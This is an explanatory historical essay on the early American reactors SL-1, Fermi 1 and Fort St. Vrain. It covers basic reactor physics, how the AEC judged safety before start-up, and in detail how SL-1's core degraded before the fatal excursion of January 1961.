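# SL-1, Fermi 1 and Fort St. Vrain: what three early reactors revealed that design analysis had missed

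## How a new reactor's safety was judged before it had run

SL-1, Fermi 1 and Fort St. Vrain were American nuclear reactors of new design that failed in different ways once they ran. SL-1, a small Army prototype in Idaho, exploded on 3 January 1961 and killed the three men working on it. Fermi 1, on the Michigan shore of Lake Erie, melted part of its fuel in October 1966. Fort St. Vrain, in Colorado, had no accident on that scale, but for years water leaked into a cooling circuit that should have held only dry helium. Engineers had analysed each plant before start-up, and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal body that both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1975, had let each one start.

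### The physics of a controllable reactor

When a uranium-235 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it usually splits. This process, called fission, releases heat and two or three neutrons, some of which split other nuclei. A reactor is critical when each fission leads, on average, to exactly one more, which keeps the reaction steady. Criticality is not in itself dangerous, since any reactor running at constant power is critical.

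Slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily than fast ones, so most reactors contain a moderator, a material that slows neutrons by collision. They also need a coolant to carry the heat away. In SL-1, ordinary water did both jobs. Fort St. Vrain used graphite as its moderator and helium as its coolant. Fermi 1 was a fast reactor, so it had no moderator. According to the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Status Report on Fast Reactors as of 1959* (1960), fast neutrons let a reactor breed new fuel from ordinary uranium, in a small core with a high power density. Water would slow the neutrons, so the designers used liquid sodium. Sodium boils at 1,620°F (about 880°C) and therefore does not need high pressure, but it reacts with water and moist air.

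Reactivity measures how far a reactor is from the steady state. If each fission leads to k further fissions, the reactivity is (k − 1)/k, usually given as a percentage. Power is steady when reactivity is zero, rises when it is positive and falls when it is negative. How fast it rises depends on a small minority of the neutrons. About 99.3% of the neutrons from uranium-235 are prompt, meaning they appear at the instant of fission and cause the next fission in well under a thousandth of a second. The other 0.7% are delayed neutrons, released when certain fragments of the split nuclei decay. The *Supplement to Chapter 8 of Reactor Theory Fundamentals* (2004) gives their average delay as 12.5 seconds. This raises the average time between generations, across all neutrons, to roughly a tenth of a second, which is slow enough for machinery to respond.

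*Reactor Period*, a chapter of a US Department of Energy training handbook, contains the equation that turns reactivity into speed. For a fixed reactivity ρ, smaller than the delayed fraction β, it reduces to

T ≈ ℓ/ρ + (β − ρ)/(λρ)

Here T is the reactor period, the time in which power grows by a factor of about 2.7. The time between generations of prompt neutrons is ℓ, and λ is the rate at which the delayed neutrons' parent nuclei decay. The *Supplement* gives β = 0.007 and λ = 0.08 per second. A worked example from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) implies that ℓ is 0.00006 seconds.

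Suppose someone adds 0.5% of reactivity to a reactor at steady power. The prompt term is about a hundredth of a second and the delayed term is 5 seconds. Power first jumps to about three and a half times its old level, because the prompt neutrons respond at once. The delayed neutrons then limit its growth to a factor of 2.7 about every 5 seconds. (The equation treats all delayed neutrons as one group. A calculation with the usual six groups gives nearer 2 seconds.) This growth is fast, and no sensible operator would add so much reactivity in one step, but an automatic system has time to push neutron absorbers into the core.

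If the reactivity is instead 2%, it exceeds β, so the prompt neutrons can sustain the chain reaction alone and the reactor is prompt critical. The delayed neutrons no longer limit how fast the power rises, and the period becomes ℓ/(ρ − β), or 0.00006/0.013, which is less than five thousandths of a second. If nothing intervened, the power would multiply more than a billionfold in a tenth of a second. A control rod dropped from rest falls only about five centimetres in that time. The core itself stops the excursion when the fuel heats and expands, the water boils, or the structure flies apart, each of which lowers the reactivity. The IAEA notes that operators of TRIGA research reactors go past prompt critical on purpose, with fuel designed for it. In an ordinary core, the shutdown may come only when the fuel is destroyed.

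Control rods contain a material that absorbs neutrons, such as cadmium, and operators lower or raise them to adjust the reactivity. A rod's worth is the change in reactivity it makes over its full travel. A scram drops or drives the rods in quickly. Since fuel burns up, designers load a fresh core with more of it than criticality requires, and the rods have to offset the excess reactivity. A burnable poison, an absorber fixed in the core that is used up along with the fuel, offsets part of it.

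The shutdown margin is how far below criticality a core sits with its rods inserted. If a core would be at +3% reactivity with every rod out, and its rods are worth 5% together, its margin is 2%. How that worth is divided among the rods matters as much as the total. If one rod accounts for 3 of those 5 points, by simple addition lifting it alone puts the core at +1%, past prompt critical.

A reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the fragments left by fission go on decaying. Just after a scram from long running at full power, this decay heat is some 6 or 7% of the earlier output, and it falls to around 1% over the next few hours. For SL-1, whose full thermal power was 3 megawatts (MW), the initial decay heat would be about 200 kilowatts, as much as the plant's whole electrical output. For a plant the size of Fort St. Vrain, it would be more than 50 MW. A reactor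 therefore needs cooling even when it is shut down, and fuel that loses its coolant can melt long after the control rods are fully inserted.

### The hazards report and its reviewers

In the 1950s a new reactor had no operating record to judge it by, so its designers wrote a hazards report. In it they described the plant and its site, went through the accidents they could think of, and argued that the plant would prevent or contain them. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a government laboratory in Tennessee, noted in the foreword to one of its hazards reports that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) required such a report before a new reactor could operate, and that the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) had to approve it. The ACRS was a panel of part-time outside experts. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which succeeded the AEC as regulator, dates the panel to 1953.

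The AEC licensed privately owned plants in two steps, as Walker and Wellock (2010) describe in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*. It first issued a construction permit, based on a safety analysis that could still have gaps, and granted an operating licence only once the finished plant met the agency's requirements. The regulatory staff and the ACRS reviewed each application separately, and the commissioners decided. The AEC judged applications case by case because the designs differed too much for common standards. It issued Fermi 1's construction permit in August 1956 with the word "conditional" added, which left the owners to settle open safety questions during construction.

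AEC officials knew that this was debatable. Congress had also ordered them to encourage a nuclear industry, and one commissioner, Willard Libby, said in 1955 that he feared needless regulation would stop it from getting started. Walker and Wellock judge that the agency found it easier to assume that safety questions would be answered than that anyone would build reactors. That seems fair on the Fermi 1 permit, though they add that the staff's rules drew carefully on the best science available. That science was limited, and experience gave no firm guidance on how radiation affects reactor materials, how long steel lasts under stress in a reactor, or how water reacts with uranium and aluminium there. The ACRS chairman, C. Rogers McCullough, told Congress in 1956 that deciding whether a hazard was low enough was "a matter of competent judgment".

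SL-1 belonged to the AEC itself. Tardiff, an officer in the AEC's reactor development division, counted only two truly independent reviews of its overall safety (*Some Aspects of the WTR and SL-1 Accidents*, 1962). The AEC's licensing division and the ACRS made the first before the reactor started. A separate group within Combustion Engineering made the second in February 1959, when that company took over as operating contractor and the core was still nearly new. The reactor then ran for almost two more years without another independent review.

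### The maximum credible accident

The central safety argument of the period rested on one hypothetical accident. *Calculation of Distance Factors for Power and Test Reactor Sites* (DiNunno, Anderson and colleagues, 1962) sets out the AEC's method. Analysts identified the kinds of accident they could foresee in a plant, estimated the consequences, and then postulated a "maximum credible accident", whose hazard no other believable accident would exceed during the plant's life. For a water-cooled reactor, this was usually the complete break of a major pipe. The coolant would flash to steam, the fuel would melt from its own decay heat, and radioactive material would escape into the building.

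Three barriers stand between the fuel and the public: the metal cladding round the fuel, the vessel and piping that hold the coolant, and the containment building. The calculation assumes that the first two have failed. In the AEC's worked case, all of the noble gases, half of the halogens (mainly iodine) and 1% of the solids enter the building, which then leaks at 0.1% a day. The site passes if a person at its boundary would receive no more than 25 rem to the whole body and 300 rem to the thyroid in the first two hours. The rem is a unit of radiation dose, and under the guidelines of the day 25 rem was a once-in-a-lifetime emergency exposure for a radiation worker.

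The strength of this argument is that if the building can hold what comes out of a melted core, it hardly matters whether analysts foresaw what melted it. But the argument depends on which accidents count as "credible" and on whether the building holds. DiNunno and colleagues listed two basic problems. It was difficult to fix a reasonable upper limit on credible accidents, and the AEC had to judge a site before designers had settled many of the details that affect what can go wrong. Analysts also could not attach probabilities to accidents. Some of the experts behind a 1957 AEC study had refused to express the chance of a major accident as a number, though all of them agreed that it was exceedingly low.

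The AEC published its draft siting rule for comment in February 1961 and collected the replies in *Comments on Site Criteria* (1961). Consolidated Edison, the New York utility, thought the draft's best feature was that it set limits for a maximum credible accident. A research group at the University of Michigan Law School doubted that anyone could identify such an accident as precisely as the rule seemed to require. It noted that smaller, likelier accidents might matter more, at least for test reactors, and proposed that applicants identify all credible types of accident and that the safety decision not rest on the worst alone. Oak Ridge objected that the AEC had written the draft around water reactors in pressure-tight buildings.

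Fermi 1 and Fort St. Vrain did not use water to cool the core, so their analysts had much less experience to draw on when they constructed a worst case. SL-1 stood on a remote government site in a steel building with ordinary doors and no pressure-tight containment. The building still kept in most of the radioactive particles when the reactor exploded, and a standards committee replying to the AEC that spring suggested that the accident might justify relaxing the siting rules. This was reasonable as a point about distances to the public, but it also shows how narrow the test was, because the accident could count as reassuring evidence even though it had killed the reactor's whole crew.

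The argument for relying on containment weakened as plants grew larger. By the mid-1960s, according to the NRC's *Severe Accident Regulatory Decisions*, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had begun to worry that a melted core in a large plant might breach the containment. If so, the containment was not an independent last barrier, because the accident itself could make it fail.

### What tests could check in advance

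Designers checked their calculations with critical experiments, in which physicists assemble a core, or a close imitation of it, and bring it just to criticality at almost no power. They can then measure how much fuel criticality takes and how much each control rod changes the core's reactivity (the rod's "worth"). For fast reactors with uranium fuel, according to the AEC's status report, such experiments had confirmed calculated critical masses to within a few percent and had checked the worth of the control materials meant for Fermi 1. Fewer measurements had been made for plutonium fuel, and one basic constant was still uncertain by a factor of two.

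At SL-1, the zero-power experiments shaped the design. Tardiff reports that the core had room for 59 fuel assemblies, but that the experiments showed 40 were enough, with five control rods instead of nine. The experiments also let the builders adjust the amount of burnable poison before they raised the power.

A core at zero power, however, stays cool, so nothing boils, swells, bends or wears, and no fuel burns up. Component tests supply some of the missing evidence by running a pump or a rod drive for long periods in hot coolant. Fermi 1's builders planned to go further and operate the whole primary sodium system for a year at plant temperatures with dummy fuel, expecting to confirm its mechanical and hydraulic behaviour and demonstrate its integrity. This test could show how the parts behaved together when hot, but only running the reactor could show how they behaved with fission heating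 the fuel and over years of service.

### Four kinds of plant

Engineers built reactors for different purposes, and the significance of a surprise depended on the purpose. They built experimental reactors to answer questions of physics or engineering. EBR-I, an AEC reactor in Idaho that began operating in December 1951, showed that a fast reactor with liquid-metal cooling could work. Its core later melted during special physics tests, and designers learned something they needed to know about fast reactors from the accident.

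SL-1 was a prototype, a small plant built to try out a design before anyone built more of them. The military wanted small nuclear plants for remote bases, and the builders imitated Arctic conditions in the Idaho desert. They installed dummy piles like those that would hold a building above permafrost, and used gravel as shielding because it would be available at the bases. Once the reactor was running, its operators gathered data on performance and fuel burnup, tested improved parts for later models, and trained military crews.

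A demonstration plant is built at near-commercial scale to show that a design works in a utility's service. The AEC announced a programme of such plants in January 1955, offering research help and free use of fuel to companies that would pay for construction. Walker and Wellock write that the programme was meant to explore the technical and economic feasibility of several designs, none of which had yet emerged as the best. Mounfield, in *Safety issues siting nuclear power plants*, emphasises that the plants were meant to convince utilities that nuclear power was feasible and desirable. These aims conflict, because an honest trial may reveal faults that discourage utilities. Fermi 1 was the first proposal submitted under the programme.

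A commercial plant is built to sell electricity, and its owner expects others to have found the faults already. Fort St. Vrain was close to a commercial plant, since a Colorado utility was counting on its 330 MW, but in engineering terms it was a demonstration. The only earlier American helium-cooled power reactor was a much smaller plant at Peach Bottom, Pennsylvania.

Published figures for the three plants differ, mostly because they describe different things. Fermi 1's designers planned for 300 MW of heat in initial operation, but the licence for its first core allowed 200 MW. They expected the reactor to go critical in the autumn of 1960, but it did so in 1963. Fort St. Vrain first went critical in 1974, but many accounts date it from 1979, when commercial service began. The figure of 200 kilowatts for SL-1 covers only electricity, and the reactor could also supply about 380 kilowatts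 of heat to buildings.

| | SL-1 | Fermi 1 | Fort St. Vrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of plant | Prototype | Demonstration plant | Demonstration plant in commercial service |
| Reactor type | Boiling water | Fast breeder, no moderator | High-temperature gas-cooled, graphite moderator |
| Coolant | Water | Liquid sodium | Helium |
| Thermal power | 3 MW | 300 MW planned, 200 MW licensed | 842 MW |
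| Electrical power | 0.2 MW net | 100 MW planned | 330 MW |
| Site | National Reactor Testing Station, Idaho | Lagoona Beach, Michigan | Near Platteville, Colorado |
| First criticality | August 1958 | August 1963 | January 1974 |
| Main failure | Excursion and explosion, January 1961 | Partial fuel melt, October 1966 | Repeated moisture ingress |
| Closure | Wrecked in 1961, then dismantled | 1972 | 1989 |

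## A core that changed in service: SL-1 before the accident

When the AEC's licensing staff and the ACRS reviewed SL-1 in February 1958, the core had not yet been run, so they relied on calculations of how much reactivity the fuel would supply and how much of it the control rods and burnable poison would hold down. The Board that investigated the explosion concluded in the AEC's *SL-1 Accident* (1961) that the shutdown margin at start-up was probably a little smaller than intended, but adequate. Over the next two years, some of the burnable poison came off the fuel, the core gained reactivity faster than predicted, and control rods stuck more and more often. The 1958 analysis was adequate for the core as built but did not describe a core in that condition, and nobody made a new analysis for the plant as a whole. This is the first kind of gap between analysis and operation.

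### A small core with one dominant rod

The Department of Defense asked the AEC for the plant in September 1955, and the AEC assigned the design to Argonne National Laboratory. Tardiff explains that the designers had to keep the reactor small and light because the Army would have to carry every part of the plant to a remote base. They still left spare room in the core structure in case the military later wanted more power. Argonne filled only 40 of the 59 fuel positions, enough for three years at 3 MW, and used five cross-shaped control rods, leaving four slots for T-shaped rods empty.

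A control rod has the most effect where neutrons are most plentiful, which in a small core is the middle. SL-1's rod No. 9 was in the middle, and the other four were further out. Tardiff attributes the central rod's "abnormally large reactivity worth" to the effort to minimise the core's size.

Combustion Engineering's *SL-1 Reactor Accident on January 3, 1961* (1961), the operating contractor's interim report, gives figures for roughly estimating the worth of the central rod, No. 9. The five rods together were worth about 11.4% in the cold reactor, an average of 2.3% each. The company estimated that in December 1960, with the other four rods fully inserted, raising No. 9 by about 24 inches (61 cm) would have used up the whole shutdown margin of 2.9% and added another 1.8%, which makes that rod worth at least 4.7%. The comparison is rough, because a rod's worth depends on where the others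 are, but it shows why the central rod could start the chain reaction by itself. This had been true since the first start-up.

### The reactivity budget

The fresh core held 14 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which gave it about 15% excess reactivity. Boron, the burnable poison, reduced this by 11.2 percentage points. The designers expected fuel burnup to remove about 10 points over four and a half years at normal power, and accumulating fission products to remove up to 2 more. Tardiff gives the excess left for the control rods to hold as 3% at the start, though subtraction gives nearer 4%. This remaining excess was supposed to rise to a little over 3.5% in just under a year and then fall slowly, for a core life of more than three years.

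The core's excess reactivity would rise at first because boron burns up faster than uranium. Combustion Engineering calculated that by January 1961 the core should have used up 37% of its neutron-absorbing boron but only 8% of its uranium-235. Operators therefore expected to hold the rods a little further in during the first year, then keep them at about the same height, then draw them out. They could check this because the height at which the five rods, moved together as a bank, kept the reactor steady measured the core's remaining excess reactivity.

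Argonne had meant to mix the boron into the fuel but could not manufacture it that way. Instead, it put the boron in thin aluminium strips and welded them to the sides of the fuel assemblies, as engineers had done in BORAX III, an earlier experimental reactor. Every assembly had one full-length strip, and the 16 in the centre of the core also had a half-length strip. The strips made the boron easy to adjust during the zero-power experiments.

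It also meant that most of the core's reactivity control depended on strips just over half a millimetre thick, attached at a few points and immersed in hot water. The makers had planned to cover the boron with plain aluminium to protect it, but they cut the strips from larger sheets, which left the edges bare. Combustion Engineering later examined an unused strip and found that its cladding was incomplete. The zero-power experiments could not show how long the strips would stay attached.

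### The boron comes away

Engineers had worried that the fuel plates might swell under irradiation, so they scheduled assemblies for removal and inspection. In August 1959 they examined five. The fuel was in such good condition that fingerprints were still visible on the metal, according to Combustion Engineering, but the boron strips had bowed outwards between their welds by about 0.08 inches (2 mm). Some of the central assemblies were already hard to remove.

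A year later the bowing had reached 0.17 inches on one of the outer assemblies, and a central assembly took great force to remove. Both of its boron strips were missing, as was one from the neighbouring assembly. Workers recovered broken pieces from the core and flakes from the bottom of the vessel. They removed only three assemblies, because pulling out more might have knocked off more boron.

A formal report on the loss then recommended ending the inspection routine and continuing to run the reactor. Ending the routine was a reasonable way to avoid further damage, but it also meant that nobody would regularly check whether the damage was spreading. Tardiff later wrote that no information suggested the strips had changed in November and December 1960, apart from ordinary burnup. This is weak evidence that the core was stable, because people had largely stopped inspecting it.

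By the time the reactor had produced about 500 megawatt-days of heat (one megawatt-day is the output of 1 MW for a day), the core was gaining reactivity faster than calculated, and the operators were holding the control rod bank further in than expected. They did not know why until the August 1960 inspection found the missing strips.

The position of the central rod, No. 9, shows the change most plainly. Early in the core's life, with the other four rods fully inserted and the water at 83°F, the reactor went critical when the operators had raised No. 9 by 19.2 inches (49 cm). In February 1960, at the same temperature, it went critical at 16.1 inches. In September it did so at 14.3 inches with the water at 106°F, and because this core lost reactivity as it warmed, the distance at 83°F would have been slightly shorter. The distance the operators had to raise the rod to start a chain reaction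 had shrunk by a quarter. The designers had expected it to shrink somewhat during the first year, but not this much or for this long.

Nobody knew how much boron the core had lost. Combustion Engineering's staff estimated that about 18% was missing, because the core had about 2% more reactivity than predicted and the boron had been worth about 11% in total. This assumes an even loss across the core, but the inspectors had seen the worst damage in the middle. The company also warned that such estimates were unreliable. Its calculations for the new core had differed from the observed behaviour by 2 to 3%, largely because they treated the boron too simply. The outer layers of a boron strip shield the inner ones from neutrons, and the analysts had no good way to represent this for strips of two lengths in many different surroundings. They adjusted the starting point to match the real reactor,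 but their predictions for later years still had an uncertainty as large as the discrepancy they were trying to explain.

### The repair and what it left unmeasured

The practical concern was the shutdown margin. Using the most cautious of its rod measurements, Combustion Engineering estimated that the margin had fallen from 3.4% in the new core to 2.1% in September 1960. On 15 November the staff put sheets of cadmium into two of the empty T-shaped slots, which raised the margin to about 2.9%.

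This repair was sensible and shows that the staff took the loss of boron seriously. But the engineers measured its effect only with the reactor hot and running, and assumed that it would be the same in the cold reactor. They did not measure the cold position of the rod bank again, nor the height at which the central rod alone would make the core critical. Crews moved the rods by hand only when the reactor was shut down, so their safety depended on the cold figures. Combustion Engineering later estimated the central rod's critical height at the time of the accident at 17.3 inches, while the investigating Board put it between 14 and 16 inches in its interim statement of 1962, which Tardiff reproduces.

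### Rods that did not always fall

A motor raised and lowered each control rod through a rack and pinion. In a scram, a magnetic clutch released the rod from the motor and the rod fell under its own weight. But friction in the pressure seal around the drive shaft could slow or stop the fall.

Tardiff reports that a search of the operating logs found about 4,300 rod movements, of which 84, or 2%, were unsatisfactory because a rod fell too slowly, needed the motor to push it down, or would not rise before start-up. In 46 of the 84 cases, a rod did not fall freely in a scram. The problems became much more frequent in November and December 1960, when 33 of the cases occurred. Combustion Engineering counted only scrams and drop tests of more than 10 inches, and found that rods stuck in about 2.5% of them up to 18 November and in 13% from then until the reactor shut down on 23 December.

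On 20 December the plant superintendent ordered every shift to run the rods through their full travel to keep them moving freely. Two days later he suspended the exercise during a special power run. When the crew dropped the rods to shut the reactor down the next morning, two of the five did not move and a third fell half an inch and stuck. The other two, including the central rod, fell fully in about 0.8 seconds. The operators drove the three stuck rods in with the motors. An assistant supervisor recalled saying that the sticking was probably due to the missed exercise, and testimony described the rods' performance as worse than usual. After reviewing the record, the Atomic Energy Commission's Board thought it had probably been worse on some earlier occasions.

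The operating rules should have caught this problem. Operators had to test the rods before each start-up and were not to proceed if a rod took too long to fall. In practice, when a rod failed, they repeated the test. Because the sticking was erratic, a rod that failed once could easily pass the next time with the fault still present.

Investigators traced a few cases to dirt around the seals and bearings, but never identified the cause of most. The rods moved in metal channels called shrouds. Several witnesses suspected that the bowed boron strips were pushing the fuel assemblies against the shrouds, leaving the rods less room. One chief operator cited a dummy aluminium rod that had gone into its shroud only after someone cut several inches off the end.

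Combustion Engineering had a good argument against this. The central rod moved among the assemblies that carried two strips each, so it should have stuck most often if the strips were the main cause. But it had the best record of the five, with 130 successful scrams in six months and a single brief hesitation. Another explanation given to the Board fits the timing better. After mid-November, higher power and the new cadmium required the operators to raise the rods further than before, and the drives began working in a part of their range where clearances may have been tighter. The cadmium, added to make up for the lost boron, may therefore have helped to make the rods stick, but nobody established this.

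### Higher power without a new review

In 1958 the reviewers approved SL-1 for up to 3 MW. The licensing staff added that anyone who wanted to exceed that should submit a report on the extra hazards and the operating experience at 3 MW. In 1960 Combustion Engineering installed a larger condenser, of a type meant for later Army plants, and needed more steam to test it.

The AEC's Idaho Operations Office, which administered the contract, rejected a proposal to run at 8.5 MW because radiation levels in routine operation would be too high. It accepted 4.7 MW as not a significant change, although this was more than 50 percent above the approved power. The office had to seek a new review from the licensing division only if a change was significant. Combustion Engineering had written a hazards evaluation of the plant expansion in June 1960, and its own safety committee had reviewed it, but neither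 the licensing division nor the ACRS reviewed the reactor again.

The higher power changed how the reactor behaved. In a boiling reactor, reactivity falls as steam bubbles form and recovers as they clear, so at high power the output can begin to swing. During a test in November 1960, SL-1 came close to this instability and scrammed automatically on excess power. Combustion Engineering found that the cadmium had contributed by absorbing neutrons at the edge of the core, which made the power distribution more uneven. The staff restored stable running at 4.7 MW by changing the pattern in which they raised the rods. By then the missing boron, the added cadmium, the higher power and the rod drives were all affecting one another, but engineers had dealt with each separately.

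### Who knew, and who was supposed to ask

Soldiers, sailors and airmen ran SL-1 in shifts under a military plant superintendent. He answered to Combustion Engineering's operations supervisor at the site, and the supervisor answered to a project manager who split his time between Idaho and Connecticut. The company reported to the AEC's Idaho office, which reported to the Division of Reactor Development at AEC headquarters.

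News of the boron loss reached the top of this chain. According to the Atomic Energy Commission's Board, the division at headquarters knew about it, but the reports it received did not class the condition as serious. Combustion Engineering's safety committee in Connecticut reviewed the problem in November 1960.

People outside the control room mostly did not hear about the sticking rods. Tardiff writes that the rod drives had given some trouble from the beginning and that the crews had grown used to it. They formally reported very few cases, and nobody told the AEC that the trouble was becoming more frequent. The project manager and a senior colleague testified that they had not known of any significant difficulty or of the log entries. The Board suggested that sticking seals were such a familiar complaint that the staff might not have recognised a new problem behind them. The operators who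 saw the rods stick lacked the training in reactor physics to judge what it meant together with the loss of boron, and the people with that training had not heard how often it happened.

More supervision at the plant might have closed this gap. In September 1960 Combustion Engineering proposed hiring two more people so that it could have a supervisor on every shift. The AEC told it to drop the request. In November the company asked the AEC to confirm in writing that military crews were to run routine shifts unsupervised, and it had received no answer when the reactor exploded. The AEC had a reason, since one purpose of SL-1 was to find out how such a plant would run with only a military crew, as it would have to at a remote base. The company had not argued that safety required a supervisor at night, though it thought the increase in test work was a reason to reconsider.

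Military staff from outside the plant visited SL-1 about 40 times between August 1958 and October 1960, but those who left written reports had nearly always come about a particular fault or the progress of the programme. In January 1959, before Combustion Engineering took over, one group of visitors assessed the whole plant and judged it "substandard in areas of operation, design and construction, safety and maintenance". Later formal inspection teams dealt with radiation protection, health, fire and industrial safety, and included no reactor engineers.

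The AEC's Division of Compliance sent privately owned reactors an inspector with at least five years of responsible reactor experience, and where it could it kept the same inspector on a plant from construction into routine operation. SL-1 belonged to the AEC and had no licence, so the division would inspect it only on request, and nobody asked. The Army Reactors staff at headquarters thought the field office should request independent reviews. The field office's own safety visits did not cover the nuclear side. When headquarters appraised the Idaho office in 1959, it received assurances that the office was watching reactor safety but did not check them independently.

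### The Board's judgement and the reply

Curtis Nelson, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission's Board, sent its findings to the Commission's general manager in May 1961 with a covering memorandum. The Board could not say what had set off the explosion, but it judged that the core and control system had deteriorated so far in the months before that "a prudent operator would not have allowed operation of the reactor to continue" without a thorough review and suitable repairs. To the extent that these conditions had contributed to the accident, the Board placed the immediate responsibility on Combustion Engineering and held that the Idaho office and the Division of Reactor Development shared it. It cleared the military crew as a group.

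Tardiff, writing for the AEC a year later, replied that no evidence directly linked any of these conditions to the accident. He argued that each had a logical explanation in the state of the art, the budget or the way the programme was organised, though he granted that people disagreed about whether some of them should have existed. Combustion Engineering also denied that the conditions had contributed directly. Both had an interest in the answer, since the company had run the plant and Tardiff had been a project officer in the headquarters office that oversaw Army reactors.

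Even so, they may be right about the rods, since the central rod had worked well until the end. But the Board's criticism was about what a careful operator should have done with the facts available in December 1960. By then the core had lost an unknown amount of its poison, nobody had taken measurements on the repaired core while it was cold, and rods were sticking in about one in eight scrams and drop tests. That was enough to justify stopping for a review.

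The loss of boron is harder to rule out as a contributor. The explosion almost certainly happened because someone lifted the central rod too far, and the loss of boron had reduced the distance it could safely be lifted. The Board noted that with a larger shutdown margin, the same lift might not have caused the explosion. The cadmium had restored part of that margin, but nobody had measured how much farther the crew could now safely raise the rod.

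## One movable rod: the SL-1 explosion

After maintenance, SL-1's crews reassembled the control rod drives by hand, which required lifting the rods. Lifting the central rod about 17 inches (43 cm) would start the reactor. The crews were instructed not to lift a rod more than four inches, but nothing on the machine stopped them from lifting it further. This is the second kind of gap between analysis and operation, a design in which one human action can restart a shut-down reactor and only an instruction guards against it. The gap had existed since the first start-up, and the loss of boron made it worse.

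### The task on 3 January 1961

The operators had shut SL-1 down on 23 December for maintenance and planned to return it to power on 4 January. The only job planned inside the core was to place some 45 thin aluminium wires, loaded with pellets of cobalt alloy, between the fuel plates. Cobalt becomes radioactive when it absorbs neutrons, so these "flux wires" would show how the neutrons were distributed. The wires had to go in through openings in the vessel's lid, and the control rod drives were in the way. One crew took the drives apart in the early hours of 3 January. The day shift put in the wires under Combustion Engineering's supervision, and the evening and night crews were left to put the drives back.

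The evening crew, a chief operator (the shift supervisor), an operator-mechanic and a trainee, came on at 4 p.m. According to the Atomic Energy Commission's Board, the first two had specific training for the job and had done it at least four times. Each control rod hung from a toothed rack that came up through the lid. During the work a C-clamp held the rack two or three inches above its lowest position. To take the clamp off, someone had to raise the rod slightly with a handling tool and then lower it.

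The training procedure set the four-inch limit but gave no reason for it, so anyone who learned the job from it would not learn that a much longer lift would start the reactor. The Board noted that a mechanical restraint on how far or how fast a man could pull the rod would have prevented the accident. All three men were at the reactor, so nobody was in the control room watching the neutron instruments.

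An automatic alarm reached the site's fire stations at 9:01 p.m. Firefighters found nobody in the building next to the reactor, and their instruments showed radiation rising as they approached the stairs. Rescuers then found two of the men on the reactor room floor. The radiation there was about 1,000 roentgens an hour, and half an hour's exposure would usually be fatal. One man was still alive. Rescuers had brought him out by about 11 p.m., but he died soon afterwards of a head wound. Recovering the other two bodies took several more days.

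### From the lift to the peak

The Board reported in May 1961, before anyone could examine the core closely. It did not know where the central rod had been at the moment of the explosion, and it warned that the cause might never become clear. General Electric took over the recovery that month. Its staff moved the vessel to a heavily shielded workshop, cut it open and took the core apart. The company's *Final Report of SL-1 Recovery Operation* (1962) reconstructs the explosion from what they found.

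The first step was to work out how far the central rod had to be raised for the reactor to go critical. The operators had measured this height at 14.3 inches in September 1960, but the cadmium they added in November increased it, and nobody measured it again. General Electric estimated that the new height was 16.7 inches. It put the prompt critical position at 17.6 inches, so delayed neutrons slowed the rise in power over less than an inch of rod travel. A man lifting the rod without special effort would move it through that distance in about a fiftieth of a second.

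The rod reached 20 inches, where General Electric estimated the core's excess reactivity at 2.4%, give or take 0.3 percentage points. Past prompt critical, the reactor period, a measure of how fast power grows, is T ≈ ℓ/(ρ − β), where ℓ is the time between generations of prompt neutrons, ρ is the excess reactivity and β is the delayed neutron fraction. General Electric used 0.000061 seconds for ℓ. With β at 0.007, the period is 0.000061/(0.024 − 0.007), or 3.6 milliseconds. The formula also reproduces the other periods that General Electric listed for SL-1.

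| Reactivity | Period from the formula | General Electric's value |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 6.1 milliseconds | 6.0 milliseconds |
| 2.0% | 4.7 milliseconds | 4.5 milliseconds |
| 2.2% | 4.1 milliseconds | 4.0 milliseconds |
| 2.4% | 3.6 milliseconds | 3.5 milliseconds |
| 3.6% | 2.1 milliseconds | 2.0 milliseconds |

General Electric settled on a period of 4 milliseconds for the accident, which corresponds to a reactivity of about 2.2%. The rod may not quite have reached 20 inches when the power peaked, and the warming fuel and water would already have reduced the reactivity slightly.

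Power climbed to about 19 gigawatts, more than 6,000 times the 3 megawatts for which reviewers had approved the plant. General Electric assumed that the reactor was producing 300 to 400 watts as it passed through critical. Growing from 400 watts to 19 gigawatts takes just under 18 periods of 4 milliseconds each, or about 70 milliseconds, which is shorter than human reaction time.

The core then shut itself down, but too late to save the fuel. Heat expanded the fuel plates and the water, which removed some reactivity. Steam would remove much more by pushing water out of the core, because SL-1 needed water to slow its neutrons. Experiments with other reactors suggested that when power rises this fast, steam begins to form only about 3 milliseconds after the plate surface reaches boiling temperature. That delay is most of a period, long enough for the power to more than double. By the time steam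 ended the rise, the centres of the hottest plates had reached about 2,060°C, the temperature at which the fuel begins to vaporise, while the plates' outer surfaces had not yet melted.

As the power fell, about 5% of the plate area in the 16 central fuel assemblies reached the vaporisation temperature and burst. Melting spread outwards to the plate surfaces across about a fifth of the whole core. The chain reaction released 130 megawatt-seconds of energy in total. SL-1 produced that much heat every 43 seconds when running at 3 megawatts, so the damage came from the speed of the release rather than the amount of energy.

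### What supports this account

The central rod was the most direct evidence. The pressure had crushed the metal channel around its blade, gripping the blade at 20 inches, give or take half an inch. The blade had no marks of sliding after that. The other four control rods were fully inserted. General Electric judged that the channel had closed at or very near the moment of peak power, and calculated that no plausible force could have moved the rod more than half an inch while most of the energy was being released.

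Other evidence from the rod mechanism gave two different positions, both from later moments in the explosion. Recovery workers found the upper part of the mechanism lying across the lid, with the rod only 2½ inches out relative to its plug. But a guide tube had collapsed onto the rod, and matching imprints on both showed that the rod had been 26½ inches out when that happened. The channel gripped the blade first, at 20 inches. It then tore loose from the core and was carrying the blade upwards when the tube collapsed. Finally, impacts above the reactor drove the rod back through the tube to where the workers found it. General Electric called this a possible sequence and did not insist on every detail.

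The handling tool had lodged in the ceiling above the reactor with the broken end of the central rod's rack still inside it, which linked the rod to the job in progress. A broken C-clamp lay on the floor above. General Electric concluded from the positions of the bodies that two of the men had been standing on the reactor's lid, and that someone had been raising the rod to remove the clamp.

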